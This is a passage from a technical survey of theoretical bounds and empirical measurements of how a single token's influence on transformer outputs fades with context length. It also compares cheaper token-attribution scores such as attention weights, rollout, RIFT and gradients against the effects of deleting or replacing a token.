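Both proofs bound the change one layer at a time. Let Δ_l(j) be the change at position j after l layers. In the first layer, only the exchanged token differs, and its attention weight at position j is O(1/j), so Δ_1(j) is also O(1/j). In the second layer, position j averages over these changes. Their sum up to j is about ln j, so the average is about (ln j)/j.

For a general layer l, suppose that the changes after layer l − 1 are of order (ln w)^(l−2)/w at each position w. The next average is then of order

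(1/j) Σ_{w≤j} (ln w)^(l−2) / w ≈ (ln j)^(l−1) / [(l − 1) j]

because the integral of (ln w)^(l−2)/w is (ln w)^(l−1)/(l − 1). Each relay therefore contributes one logarithm. The first layer contributes none, since it has nothing to relay yet.

A change in position j's own query affects all of its scores at once, but this effect is only a constant times Δ_{l−1}(j), which has one fewer logarithmic factor. Changes in the keys change the weights by an amount of the same order as the average above. The feed-forward layer and the residual connection contribute only constant factors. After L layers, there are L − 1 logarithmic factors.

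No proof can remove these logarithms without further assumptions. For every depth L, Qiao and colleagues construct a model whose output changes by at least a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n. Its query and key matrices are zero, which makes attention uniform. Its value matrix is the identity, and its feed-forward layers do nothing. Xiang's exact solution of the uniform-attention model has a leading term with the same power of the logarithm, divided by (L − 1)!. The factorial comes from the division by l − 1 in each integral. The rate is therefore the best possible over all models, though a particular trained model may behave quite differently. With twelve layers, (ln n)^11/n rises until n is about 60,000 and only then falls toward zero.

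Xiang's bound extends to the next-token probabilities if the text so far is the same in both runs. But the bounds sum to infinity over all future steps, so the theorem doesn't rule out small differences adding up to a lasting effect of the prompt on a long generation. In free generation, the prompt can also change the generated text, which can then carry information about the prompt to later steps.

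Qiao and colleagues use their bound to study what a model can compute when it writes out reasoning before its answer. Two long arithmetic problems can differ in one digit and have different answers, so a model that solves both must at some point write different tokens for them. Until then it has written the same text for both, so its inputs still differ in only one token, and the bound implies that the difference between its outputs goes to zero as the length n grows. If the model prefers its chosen token by a fixed margin at every step, the outputs must differ by at least a fixed amount where the texts diverge, which is impossible once the problems are long enough. No single transformer can therefore do arithmetic of every length with a fixed margin. The argument still works when the number of changed tokens grows with n, as long as it grows no faster than n^c for some c < 1.

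Pasten and colleagues prove a weaker statement under much weaker assumptions. For any causal model and any tolerance, there is a share δ of the context such that replacing up to that share of the tokens, excluding the last, changes the output probabilities by no more than the tolerance. A single token is less than that share once the context length n exceeds 1/δ. The proof requires only continuous model components and bounded position encodings, not Lipschitz constants, but it doesn't give the rate at which a token's influence shrinks.

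### From exchanging a token to deleting it

Most of these theorems compare two inputs of the same length.

| Result | Attention | What differs between the inputs | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hahn | full | one token | O(1/n) |
| Li and colleagues | full | one example out of m − 1 | O(1/m) |
| Pasten and colleagues | causal | a small share of the tokens | goes to zero, no rate |
| Qiao and colleagues | causal | one token | O((ln n)^(L−1) / n) |
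| Xiang | causal | a whole prompt of up to P tokens | O(P (ln t)^(L−1) / t) |

A bound on the effect of exchanging a token doesn't bound the effect of deleting it, since replacing an attention sink can be harmless even when evicting it is not. A bound for deletion does give one for exchange, at least when the token is deleted by masking. If we mask a token at every layer, the later states no longer depend on which token it was. An exchange is therefore equivalent to masking the old token and then unmasking the new one, so its effect is at most the sum of the two masking effects.

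Xiang's theorem applies to deleting a token only if we count everything up to the deletion as the prompt, as in the previous section. The bound therefore goes to zero as the text after the deletion becomes far longer than the text before it, but it is uninformative for a token that stays in the middle of a growing context.

For masking, the previous section's recursion for one masked token applies. Let the token be at position c and the query at position n. The first layer changes the query's state by at most a constant divided by n. The changes that the second layer averages add up to at most a constant times ln(n/c). By induction, the final change is at most a polynomial of degree L − 1 in ln(n/c), divided by n. Under the same assumptions, masking therefore has the same worst-case rate as exchange, and the logarithm does not grow if the token stays at a fixed fraction of the context.

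Evicting a token from the KV cache allows even less indirect influence through other positions, because the states already cached there don't change. The final state of the first query after the eviction therefore changes by O(1/n), with no logarithmic factors.

### How a token can keep its influence

All the rates hold only for fixed weights and a fixed number of layers. Hahn points out that for any maximum length we can build a transformer that solves parity perfectly up to that length, but the model or its weights have to grow with the maximum.

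Bounded scores are another condition, and scaling the scores with context length removes it. If we multiply every score by log n, the softmax exponentiates it to n^(s_j). A token whose original score is higher than all the others by g, where the others are equal, then has weight

n^g / (n^g + n − 1)

With the scaling, the weight approaches one half as n grows if g = 1, and approaches 1 if g = 2. Without it, the weight would fall roughly as e^g/n for any fixed g. Xiang notes that the theorem doesn't apply to Scalable-Softmax, a form of attention that uses such scaling, and predicts that Scalable-Softmax would retain information about the prompt for longer. Pasten and colleagues found that log-length scaling made predictions much more sensitive to changes in the input, which fits this prediction.

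Hard attention is the extreme case, giving all the weight to the highest-scoring token. To check that a string contains only ones, a head can score any zero above any one, so a single zero among a million ones determines its output. But not all tokens can keep their full influence at once. Hahn proves that hard attention can't solve parity at every length either, because for any such model we can fix a small fraction of the input bits so that the output depends on at most c of the rest, where c doesn't grow with the input length.

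Normalisation can also restore an influence that attention has diluted. Suppose that flipping a bit changes a two-entry hidden state from (1/n, −1/n) to (−1/n, 1/n). Normalisation turns these into (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the distance between them doesn't depend on n. Xiang's assumption of a minimum vector length rules this out. Hahn and Rofin (2024) report in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that Chiang and Cholak used layer normalisation to construct a transformer that computes parity, but couldn't find such a solution by training.

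The small ε in real implementations of normalisation limits this enlargement. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that for any ε above zero, one bit's influence on the final position is again O(1/n) in a model with full attention. On long enough inputs, such a model can't compute, with a fixed margin, any function whose output can change when one bit is flipped, even one that just returns the first bit of the string.

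### Sensitive functions and typical inputs

This last conclusion seems too pessimistic, because transformers learn to report the first bit quite easily, though they have great difficulty with parity. A worst-case bound on the influence of one token can't explain this difference, since flipping one bit can reverse the answer in both tasks.

Hahn and Rofin count how many tokens matter on a typical input. For a function with two possible outputs, the sensitivity of a string is the number of bits that change the output when flipped one at a time. Its average over all strings of length n is n for parity, 1 for reporting the first bit, and about √n for deciding whether ones are in the majority. For functions with real-valued outputs, they sum the squares of the changes instead, so an average of 1 can come from one decisive token or from many tokens that each have a little influence.

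In the worst-case bounds, the constant is exponential in the size of the attention scores. Hahn and Rofin show that for nearly all random strings, a factor of log n can replace the exponential from the first layer. A model can thus use large first-layer scores to pick out one token without weakening their bound. They also keep track of normalisation through a quantity B, which multiplies together, over all layers, one plus the largest factor by which normalisation rescales any state. If H is the number of heads and K depends on the weights but not on n, then

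K · (average of B²) ≥ (average sensitivity) / √(n log n) − H/n

For parity, the right-hand side grows almost as fast as √n, so either the weights or the rescaling must grow with length. The inequality does not require either to grow for a model that reports the first bit or computes the majority.

They also prove that a transformer that computes parity is fragile. If its weights are randomly perturbed, then for long enough inputs the mean squared change in its output is about 1 or more in a wide model, however small the perturbation. The correct outputs are 1 and −1, so a mean squared change of 1 is what we would see if every output fell to 0. In their experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits, this fragility increased steadily with length for parity. For the other functions it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly increased. This fragility is a good explanation of why training struggles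 with parity, but the theory covers full attention and uniformly random bits, which are very different from ordinary text.

Letting the model write down the running parity after each bit avoids most of the problem. Each step then depends only on the next bit and the previous result, and Hahn and Rofin found little fragility even at lengths of around 300. In a causal model, though, Qiao and colleagues' theorem still applies to each step, because one bit far back in the context has to decide the step's result. The intermediate steps don't stop each token's influence from being diluted as the context grows.

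Kövér and colleagues extend the analysis to ε = 0, where normalisation can enlarge a change without limit. They show that for almost every choice of weights, once inputs are long enough, there are many strings on which no single bit flip changes the model's answer. With 4,096 entries per hidden state and 32 layers, there are at least about n^59 such strings of length n. Parity and reporting the first bit have no such strings, so almost every model eventually fails at both. Majority has exponentially many, so the theorem doesn't rule it out, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that a non-negligible share of weight settings can compute it. Their trained models did learn to report the first bit at moderate lengths, which is compatible with the theorem because it doesn't give the length at which models fail.

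## How close are the bounds to what trained models do?

At the context lengths in use today, the bounds for whole networks allow much larger changes than any trained model shows. Trained models are more consistent with the idea behind the bounds, which is that a token's influence fades as attention spreads over more tokens. Inside these models, though, influence has so far faded more slowly than 1/n.

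### The bounds in numbers

Qiao and colleagues' bound contains (ln n)^(L−1)/n, which rises until n = e^(L−1). With 32 layers, it starts to fall only after about 3 × 10^13 tokens and drops below 1 only after about 10^68. Xiang's version, (L + ln t)^(L−1)/t, falls from the start, but with 32 layers it begins at 32^31, or about 5 × 10^46.

Part of the bound's size comes from rounding up in the proof. In each layer l after the first, Xiang replaces the factor 1/L + 1/(l − 1) with 2, which can make the bound for 32 layers up to 10^38 times larger.

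The attention scores matter even more. Xiang measured the logit spread S of late queries in Pythia-160m on 400 combinations of a prompt and a following text. Before training, the median spread was about 2 and the maximum was 4.3. After training, the median was 17 to 18 in the first three layers, so e^S at the median exceeded 10^7. In deep layers the spread reached at least 69, where the smallest attention weights are too small to represent as 32-bit numbers.

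Suppose the spread S is 17 and we mask one token. The direct term in our bound is 2(1 + μ) e^S V / (c + i), where c + i is the number of tokens the query sees. No attention output is longer than V, so the direct change can't exceed 2(1 + μ)V. The direct term improves on that limit only when the context exceeds e^17, or about 24 million tokens, and Pythia's context holds at most 2,048. Relay loosens the bound further, because the constant K₂ contributes another factor of e^S in every layer. If all the other constants were 1, the factors from twelve layers would multiply to e^(12·17), or about 10^88.

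With Γ = 1 and twelve layers, Li and colleagues' bound is informative only for prompts longer than about 670 million tokens. This estimate is optimistic, since Γ = 1 allows a logit spread of at most 1. With Γ = 17, the factor for a single layer is 4.3 × 10^8.

Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with 145 million parameters while limiting the size of the weight matrices, which gave them a Lipschitz bound on the whole network's response to any change in the input. To match an ordinary model's accuracy of 39.4 per cent at predicting the next token, they had to let the bound grow to 10^264. Keeping it below 10 reduced accuracy to 21.2 per cent. But in the model with the 10^264 bound, no entry of any internal vector exceeded 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, compared with a maximum of 148,480 in the ordinary model. They conclude that the model operates far from the worst case. This is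 plausible, although small internal vectors are only indirect evidence of low sensitivity.

| Expression | Setting | Value |
|---|---|---|
| (ln n)^(L−1) / n | 32 layers | rises until 3 × 10^13 tokens, below 1 after 10^68 |
| (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t | 32 layers | 5 × 10^46 at t = 1, below 1 after 10^71 |
| ((1 + Γ)e^Γ)^D | Γ = 1, 12 layers | 6.7 × 10^8 |
| ((1 + Γ)e^Γ)^D | Γ = 17, 12 layers | 5 × 10^103 |
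| e^S | Pythia-160m, untrained, median | about 7 to 10 |
| e^S | Pythia-160m, trained, layers 1 to 3, median | more than 10^7 |
| Whole-network Lipschitz bound | 145 million parameters, ordinary accuracy | 10^264 |

### How fast a prompt fades from the hidden states

Xiang also measured the decay directly, by following both prompts of a pair with the same human-written continuation and comparing the hidden states along it. Any difference between the states must then come from the prompts.

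Xiang averaged the difference over eight continuations for each pair of prompts and over windows of 16 tokens. The windows were placed at doubling distances, up to 1,024 tokens for Pythia and 2,048 for Qwen. The exponent α comes from fitting the power law t^(−α). If every query attended equally to all tokens and there were no relay, α would approach 1.

| Model | Untrained, first layer | Untrained, last layer | Trained, first layer | Trained, last layer |
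|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | not measured | not measured | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Beyond the first few layers, α is mostly between 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models and between 0.2 and 0.5 in untrained ones, so the prompt's influence fades faster with distance in trained models. When the distance grows 64-fold, the difference shrinks about 16-fold with an exponent of 0.66, about 4.5-fold with an exponent of 0.36, and 64-fold with an exponent of 1. Exponents below 1 don't contradict the theorem, because it gives no useful bound at such short distances.

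The most relevant prompts here are those that differ in a single word, although the word is replaced rather than deleted. In the last layer of trained Pythia-160m, the decay exponent was 0.69 for these prompts and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences. A bigger difference between the prompts starts at a higher level but fades at about the same rate.

I am cautious about extrapolating these exponents for two reasons. First, they describe only the part of the difference that is the same for every continuation, while the theorem bounds the length of the whole difference. In the deep layers of trained Pythia-160m, that length shrank more slowly, with exponents of 0.52 to 0.57. Second, the decay isn't always a clean power law. In the first layer of trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, the exponent over the last doubling of distance was only 0.24. Xiang traces this to attention to the prompt, which oscillated by about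 30 per cent around a 1/t decline.

The theory matches untrained networks much more closely. The exact solution for uniform attention, with one fitted gain per layer, reproduced the curves of all fifteen layers that Xiang fitted in untrained Pythia-1b, with R² (the share of variance explained) of at least 0.992. Untrained heads attend almost uniformly, so the calculation can use realistic attention weights instead of worst-case ones. No comparable model exists for trained networks.

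### How training weakens relay

In untrained Pythia-160m, the relayed part of the difference hardly fades. Its exponent in layer 11 is 0.01, compared with 0.68 for the direct part. By training step 512, these exponents rise to 0.38 and 0.83.

Most of the change came between steps 128 and 512, or roughly 0.3 to 1 billion training tokens. In that period, the exponent for the whole difference in layer 11 rose from 0.41 to 0.68, and it was still 0.66 at the end of training. Attention sinks can't have started the rise, because until step 1,000 the first token received at most 0.3 per cent of the attention in every layer measured.

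Xiang then tested whether the prompt's shrinking share of attention causes the decay by raising the prompt's attention scores just enough to offset the shrinkage expected under uniform attention. In the last layer, the decay exponent α fell from 0.35 to 0.06 in the untrained model and from 0.65 to 0.25 in the trained one. An equal boost to a stretch of the continuation lowered the trained model's α only to 0.53. Boosting the prompt also raised perplexity by 16 per cent, so the model was no longer working normally. Still, the comparison is good evidence that the bounds describe the right mechanism, even though their constants are useless for trained models.

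### Distance and the prediction

A difference in the hidden states need not affect the next token much. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) measures how distant text helps prediction by giving Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B more and more of the text before a fixed passage. Each extension lowered the passage's perplexity. Barenholtz then subtracted the reduction that the same words gave when scrambled, which leaves the benefit of their order.

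Across ten collections of text from six language families, this benefit per added token fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the distance. The mean exponent was 1.04 for distances from 10 to about 1,000 tokens. At an exponent of 1, the tokens 10 to 100 positions back contribute as much in total as those 100 to 1,000 positions back. When Barenholtz used log-probabilities instead of perplexity, the mean exponent was 1.18.

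This resembles the 1/n in the theory but doesn't confirm the theory. Barenholtz measured how much adding context improves predictions, not how much deleting a single token changes them, and a distant token can change a prediction without improving it. The curve's shape may also come from the text. Models trained and tested on DNA and protein sequences showed no clean power law, and Barenholtz interprets the curve as a property of human language.

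Attention weights can follow yet another curve. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) reports that, over distances of 5 to 100 tokens, attention in four models fell exponentially and then levelled off. These weights leave out the value vectors and relay, so they don't measure how influence falls with distance.

### The average and the worst case

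A worst-case bound can be far above the average influence and still be close to the influence on some inputs. Sheriff (2026), in *End-to-End Guarantees for Masked Diffusion Models under Conditional Mixing*, measured the average and the upper end of the influence of distant tokens in the masked diffusion model MDLM. For each masked position, Sheriff kept the visible tokens within distance d and replaced those farther away with tokens from an unrelated text. The influence is the total variation distance between the model's predictions before and after the replacement, which is the amount of probability that moves.

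The mean influence halved about every 18 tokens at first and about every 56 tokens farther out. The 95th percentile fell only from 0.999 at distance 1 to 0.72 at distance 64, so in one case out of twenty, replacing everything more than 64 tokens away still moved at least 72 per cent of the probability. A bound that holds for every input has to allow for these cases.

Sheriff replaced all the distant tokens together, so a single token may have much less influence, even in the extreme cases. The form of the decay is also uncertain. An exponential fitted the means slightly better than a power law (R² of 0.989 against 0.966), but Sheriff tested distances only up to 64.

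Using average influence in a bound can make it much tighter. Sheriff proves how many steps are enough for a model like MDLM to fill in a text when it predicts several well-separated tokens at once. With the measured constants, the theorem gives about 860 steps for 1,024 tokens, while the model's output did not improve noticeably beyond 10 to 32 steps. This overestimate, by a factor of 27 to 89, is modest compared with the factors above, but the theorem does not bound what happens on an individual text.

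### Proofs for one model and one prompt

We can also keep the guarantee but narrow what it covers. In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (2025), Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron do this for a given trained model and a given piece of text. They call the model "overwhelmed" by the text if its most likely next token stays the same whatever other text, up to some length, comes between the given text and a fixed last token.

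Their algorithm compares two quantities. The worst-case deviation W is the most that the score of any vocabulary entry can differ between two choices of the free text. The peak-to-peak difference is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores for one sample of the free text. The model is overwhelmed if

W < (peak-to-peak difference) / 2

because the leading entry then loses less than half the gap and every other entry gains less than half. With a gap of 4 and a W of 1.9, the leader stays at least 0.2 ahead.

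Computing W exactly would mean trying every possible free text, so the algorithm computes an upper bound on it:

1. It finds how far the normalisation can vary over all free texts.
2. From this it gets the highest and lowest attention score that each position could have.
3. These scores limit the total attention that the free tokens could receive, which in turn limits the change in the attention output.
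4. It adds the largest possible changes through the feed-forward layer and the residual connection, and multiplies the total by the Lipschitz constant of the output matrix.

If the result is too large, the algorithm returns "Inconclusive", which doesn't mean that the free text has any influence.

Stambler and colleagues tested a narrower version on a one-layer model without a causal mask, which they had trained on news articles. The free text had to be a reordering of one passage, from either *Hamlet* or *The Old Man and the Sea*. Reordering leaves the normalisation in their model unchanged, so only attention can alter the output. They obtained proofs for some fixed texts of up to 500 tokens, including one that repeated "what is it". The bound on W barely changed for short texts, then dropped sharply at about 180 tokens and again at about 350. In some settings the proof failed once the model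 had generated a few more tokens.

A reordering keeps every token, so these tests don't cover deletion. The general algorithm would cover replacing any single token of the free text. To cover deletion, we could run it for two context lengths and check that the predicted token is the same for both. Extending the method to deeper models is harder. Stambler and colleagues write that they could do this with Lipschitz constants, but that the bounds would be too loose to be useful.

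### How differently queries attend

Another approach puts all of a layer's attention weights into a matrix A, with one row per query, and compares the rows. The Dobrushin coefficient is the largest total variation distance between any two of them:

κ(A) = ½ max_{i,k} Σ_j |A_ij − A_kj|

The coefficient κ is 0 if all queries have the same attention weights and 1 if two of them attend to entirely different tokens. If each token carries a number, averaging these numbers with the weights in A shrinks their range to at most κ times its original size. With κ = 0.3, numbers between 0 and 10 end up at most 3 apart.

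The coefficient therefore limits how much a token's influence can differ between queries, but not how large that influence is. If every query gives 99 per cent of its attention to the same token, κ is at most 0.01, yet deleting that token could change every output completely.

For several layers, the product of their coefficients bounds the coefficient of the combined matrix. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, examined such a bound, which represents each layer with its residual connection as ½(I + A), where I is the identity matrix. It uses the inequality

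κ(½(I + A)) ≤ ½(1 + κ(A))

When Rola considered only the tokens that represent parts of the image, this inequality was an exact equality for 24,566 of 24,576 combinations of an image and a layer in three sizes of DINOv2, an image model. The bound for the whole network was still 5 to 30 times the actual coefficient. For the largest model, the bound was 0.065 and the coefficient was 0.0022.

Rola attributes the excess to averaging over images and to multiplying the layers' coefficients. Multiplying them assumes that the worst-case pattern in one layer coincides with the worst-case pattern in the next, which rarely happens. The bound for the network can therefore be loose even if each layer's bound is exact.

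Rola also tested whether a single token determines the coefficient, by leaving out every pair of rows that includes the token and recording how far the maximum drops. At most two tokens per layer can cause a drop, because such a token must belong to every maximal pair. In 26 of the 48 layers, the token with the largest drop was a special one with no image content of its own, and the drop was up to 0.16. In the other 22 layers, the token was part of the image, the drop was typically about 0.001, and no part of the image came close to determining the coefficient.

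This score keeps the remaining attention weights as they were, so it does not measure the effect of deleting a token. Rola also computed it from attention averaged over 512 images, which can hide tokens that matter in only one of them.

Rola didn't test models with a causal mask, where the coefficient κ is less informative. The first token can attend only to itself, so if some later token puts only 10 per cent of its attention on the first, κ is at least 0.9 regardless of the other tokens' attention.

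### What makes a bound tighter

The simplest improvement is to use measured attention weights in place of the logit spread. With 1,000 visible tokens and a spread of 17, the spread bound allows one token a weight of up to 0.99996. If the token's measured weight is 0.001, using it makes the direct term about a thousand times smaller. The result then holds only for that prompt, and we need the weights of every head, which is about half a million numbers per head for 1,000 tokens under a causal mask. The measured weights also describe only the run with the token present, so for relay, a proof still has to limit how much the weights change when the token is removed.

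Using a separate constant for each normalisation step also tightens the bound. Xiang's bound on how much normalisation can enlarge a change uses a single constant, set by the shortest vector anywhere in the network. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one normalisation step in the first layer raises this constant to about 170, although the vectors measured at all the other steps would allow 19 or less. With separate constants, the value of 170 applies only at that step instead of at dozens of steps. However, the minimum lengths come from a sample of texts, and a strict guarantee would also require a proof that the hidden states stay within the measured range after the deletion.

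A bound is also tighter when it covers fewer layers. We could mask the token, recompute the network up to some layer, and bound only the effect of the layers above it. If each layer multiplies a change by at most 5.4, as in Li and colleagues' bound with Γ = 1, two remaining layers give a factor of 30, compared with 6.7 × 10^8 for all twelve. This requires a partial rerun for every token we want to score. When only two layers remain, finishing the run takes little more compute and gives the exact influence.

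## Which cheaper scores predict the effect of deleting a token?

Measuring the total influence of every token in a prompt takes one run of the model per token. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) replaces tokens instead of deleting them, which takes the same amount of computation. Scoring every token of a short Wikipedia question took 4.4 seconds with Qwen3-1.7B and 11.4 seconds with Llama-3.2-3B.

Scores that take less compute than deleting each token in turn use the attention weights from a single run, or add a backward pass, which computes derivatives of the answer's score. Most agree only weakly with the measured effect of deletion. The good results come from narrow settings, such as a single head, short film reviews, or questions whose answer the model can copy from one place in the text.

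In one head, deleting token j changes the output by [a_j / (1 − a_j)] (o − v_j). Every score that takes less compute than deleting the token leaves out part of this formula or part of how the rest of the network transforms the change.

| Score | What it computes for token j | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | a_j | values, subtraction from o, renormalisation, relay, later layers |
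| Weight times value norm | a_j ‖v_j‖ | subtraction from o, renormalisation, relay, later layers |
| Attention rollout | products of attention weights, summed over all routes to the answer | values, subtraction from o, renormalisation, feed-forward layers |
| Path of least resistance | strength of the best single route to the answer | the same as rollout, and all other routes |
| Gradient times input | derivative of the answer's score with respect to the embedding, times the embedding | everything beyond a straight-line estimate, including renormalisation |
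| Relevance passed back through values | a share of the answer's score, with all attention weights fixed | subtraction from o, renormalisation, changes in later attention weights |
| First-order knockout | estimated drop in a word's logit when one head can't attend to the token | relay, and all layers above the head's own |

Multiplying a token's attention weight by the norm of its value vector gives the size of the change caused by zeroing the token. Like zeroing, this score underrates attention sinks and changes when the same vector is added to every value.

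### The dispute over attention as explanation

Attention weights are already computed in every run, and by 2019 researchers often displayed them as heatmaps to explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared these weights with leave-one-out scores. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces one hidden state per word. A single attention layer averages these states, and the model predicts a label from the average.

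Jain and Wallace removed words from the text one at a time, ran the model again after each removal and measured the total variation distance between the original and new predictions. They ranked the words by this distance and by attention, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The mean τ was between 0.05 and 0.44, depending on the task and the predicted label. The tasks included sentiment, news topics, diagnoses from hospital notes, and question answering.

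Irrelevant words may lower these figures, because their ranking is mostly noise. But the same noise should affect gradients, which still agreed with the leave-one-out scores better than attention did, by more than 0.2 on average.

In a simpler model, where each word's hidden state depended only on that word, τ was about 0.375 higher on average. This suggests that τ is lower in a BiLSTM because any hidden state can contain information from other words, so removing a word also changes its neighbours' states. The attention weight on the word's own state reflects the word's effect through that state, but not its effect through its neighbours' states.

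Jain and Wallace also searched for different attention weights that would give the same prediction. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste". They found weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the prediction practically unchanged. As the formula for a single head shows, this can happen when the hidden states are similar, because their average then hardly depends on the weights.

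Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the leave-one-out comparison convincing but objected to Jain and Wallace's search for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace ran the search separately for each text, and no trained model had produced the weights they found. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

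Wiegreffe and Pinter then checked whether the models needed attention by training versions that gave every word the same weight. The table lists their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, beside Jain and Wallace's correlations for the two labels in each dataset.

| Dataset | τ between attention and leave-one-out | F1, learned attention | F1, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (hospital notes) | 0.44 and 0.38 | 0.775 | 0.706 |
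| Anemia (hospital notes) | 0.42 and 0.44 | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.30 and 0.31 | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.34 and 0.33 | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.35 and 0.32 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.05 and 0.14 | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Attention helped most on the two medical datasets, where its weights also agreed best with the leave-one-out scores. Agreement was lowest on 20 Newsgroups, where the model did almost as well without attention. AG News fits this pattern less well, and six datasets are too few to establish it, but it would make sense for attention weights to predict influence poorly when the model can do without them.

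In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter used the attention weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes task, its F1 score was 0.40 with equal weights, 0.70 with weights it learned itself and 0.75 with the BiLSTM's weights. Alternative weights, from a model trained to make the same predictions while attending differently, gave 0.50. This is good evidence that learned attention weights carry information about which words matter, although the alternative weights did just as well on the anemia task.

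Measuring only local influence avoids the problem of relay. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) did this by setting the largest attention weight to zero, renormalising the rest and checking whether the predicted label changed. It compared this with removing a random weight and found "tentatively positive" results for attention, but in many cases neither removal changed the label.

Training can also strengthen the link between a hidden state and its own word. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) added masked-word prediction for this purpose, and replacing the attention weights then changed the model's predictions more. Both results suggest that attention weights are more informative when each hidden state mainly represents its own word. In a transformer, each hidden state represents its own word less with every layer.

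### Adding up the routes through all layers

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced two scores that track information through the whole network. Attention rollout averages the heads in each layer to get a matrix Ā, forms ½(Ā + I) to include the residual connection, and multiplies these matrices across layers. A token's score is the product of the weights along each route to the answer, summed over all routes. Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow from the token to the answer.

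Both scores agreed with the effect of blanking out a word better than raw attention did. But raw attention was the only other attribution method in the comparison, as *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) pointed out.

Later tests were less favourable to rollout. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much masking each token in turn changed the predicted label's logit in BERT models that classify film reviews. The mean correlation between these changes and rollout was 0.08 on SST and 0.04 on the longer IMDb reviews.

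Jin and colleagues show why adding up routes works badly in models with a causal mask, where early tokens have far more routes to the answer. A token d positions before the answer has

(d + L − 1)! / [d! (L − 1)!]

routes to it through L layers. With 28 layers, this is 28 routes for the token just before the answer and about 3 × 10^27 for a token 100 positions back. If every connection had the same weight, attention flow would be proportional to d + 1, and rollout would grow roughly like d^(L−1).

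Real attention weights are far from equal, but the number of routes still mostly determines the scores. In the Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts. Rollout also strongly favoured early tokens in every dataset. The measured effect of replacing a token was almost unrelated to its position.

### The strongest single route

Jin and colleagues' own score, RIFT, treats the network as a circuit of resistors, in which a connection with weight c in ½(Ā + I) has resistance 1/c. The resistance of a route is the sum of the resistances of its L steps. RIFT uses only the route with the lowest resistance from a token to the answer position, and the token's score is 1 divided by that resistance.

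Staying in place has a resistance between 1 and 2 per layer, because the residual connection gives every position a weight of at least ½ on itself. Moving to another position has a resistance of 2 divided by the average attention weight, so a weight of 0.2 gives 10 and a weight of 0.01 gives 200. A single weak link therefore gives a whole route a high resistance, whereas in rollout a huge number of weak routes can add up to a large score.

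The algorithm finds the routes with the lowest resistance by working backwards from the last layer. At each position, it adds the resistance of each possible next step to the lowest resistance from there to the answer, and keeps the smallest total. One pass over the layers scores all the tokens in about 1 to 3 milliseconds.

Jin and colleagues tested RIFT on 576 prompts with four Qwen3 and Llama models. Most prompts contained a list of records and asked for a letter from one of them, and the rest asked one-word questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. In each prompt, they replaced 12 selected words one at a time with words of a similar kind, using two different substitutes for each. The effect to predict was the mean absolute change in the answer's log-probability or, for the record prompts, in the answer's lead over a wrong letter. The table gives mean Spearman correlations within prompts.

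| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Rollout | Attention flow | Agreement between two replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one record | 283 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Follow a chain of two records | 34 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.84 |
| Recall the first of two values | 131 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia questions | 128 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

The last column compares single replacements, which are noisier than the averages used for the scores. RIFT's correlation with a single replacement was 77 to 96 per cent of the correlation between two single replacements.

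Much of this success comes from separating relevant words from irrelevant ones. In the record tasks, marking every word of the relevant records would give a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's 0.52 to 0.63. Among the remaining words, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. The Wikipedia results are stronger evidence because RIFT's correlations for the two models (0.68 and 0.67) were higher than those from marking the answer word and the words shared with the question (0.61 and 0.60).

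Raw attention did better here than the earlier dispute might suggest. Jin and colleagues also scored each token by the largest average attention weight it received from the answer position in any layer. This score's correlations were 0.03 to 0.20 lower than RIFT's, at roughly 0.4 to 0.6, but well above rollout's. Adding value norms to RIFT made little difference on the records and lowered the Wikipedia correlations to 0.57 and 0.65.

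For the word that held the answer, the best route made a single jump in 94 to 100 per cent of prompts, so RIFT was following the direct path. This path suits a task in which the model copies one word, but it may work less well when the answer depends on relayed information, as in Zhou and colleagues' questions about changing facts.

The effect of replacing a token is also easier to predict in one respect than the effect of deleting it, because only deletion moves all of the token's attention weight to other tokens. RIFT doesn't model this redistribution, and Jin and colleagues didn't test it.

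### Gradients and relevance propagation

Gradient times input estimates the effect of shrinking a token's embedding to zero. On Jin and colleagues' record tasks, its correlation with the effect of replacing a token was only 0.18 to 0.33. Even in a single attention head, a linear estimate understates the effect of deletion. A model that normalises before each layer also undoes the shrinking before the embedding reaches the first attention layer.

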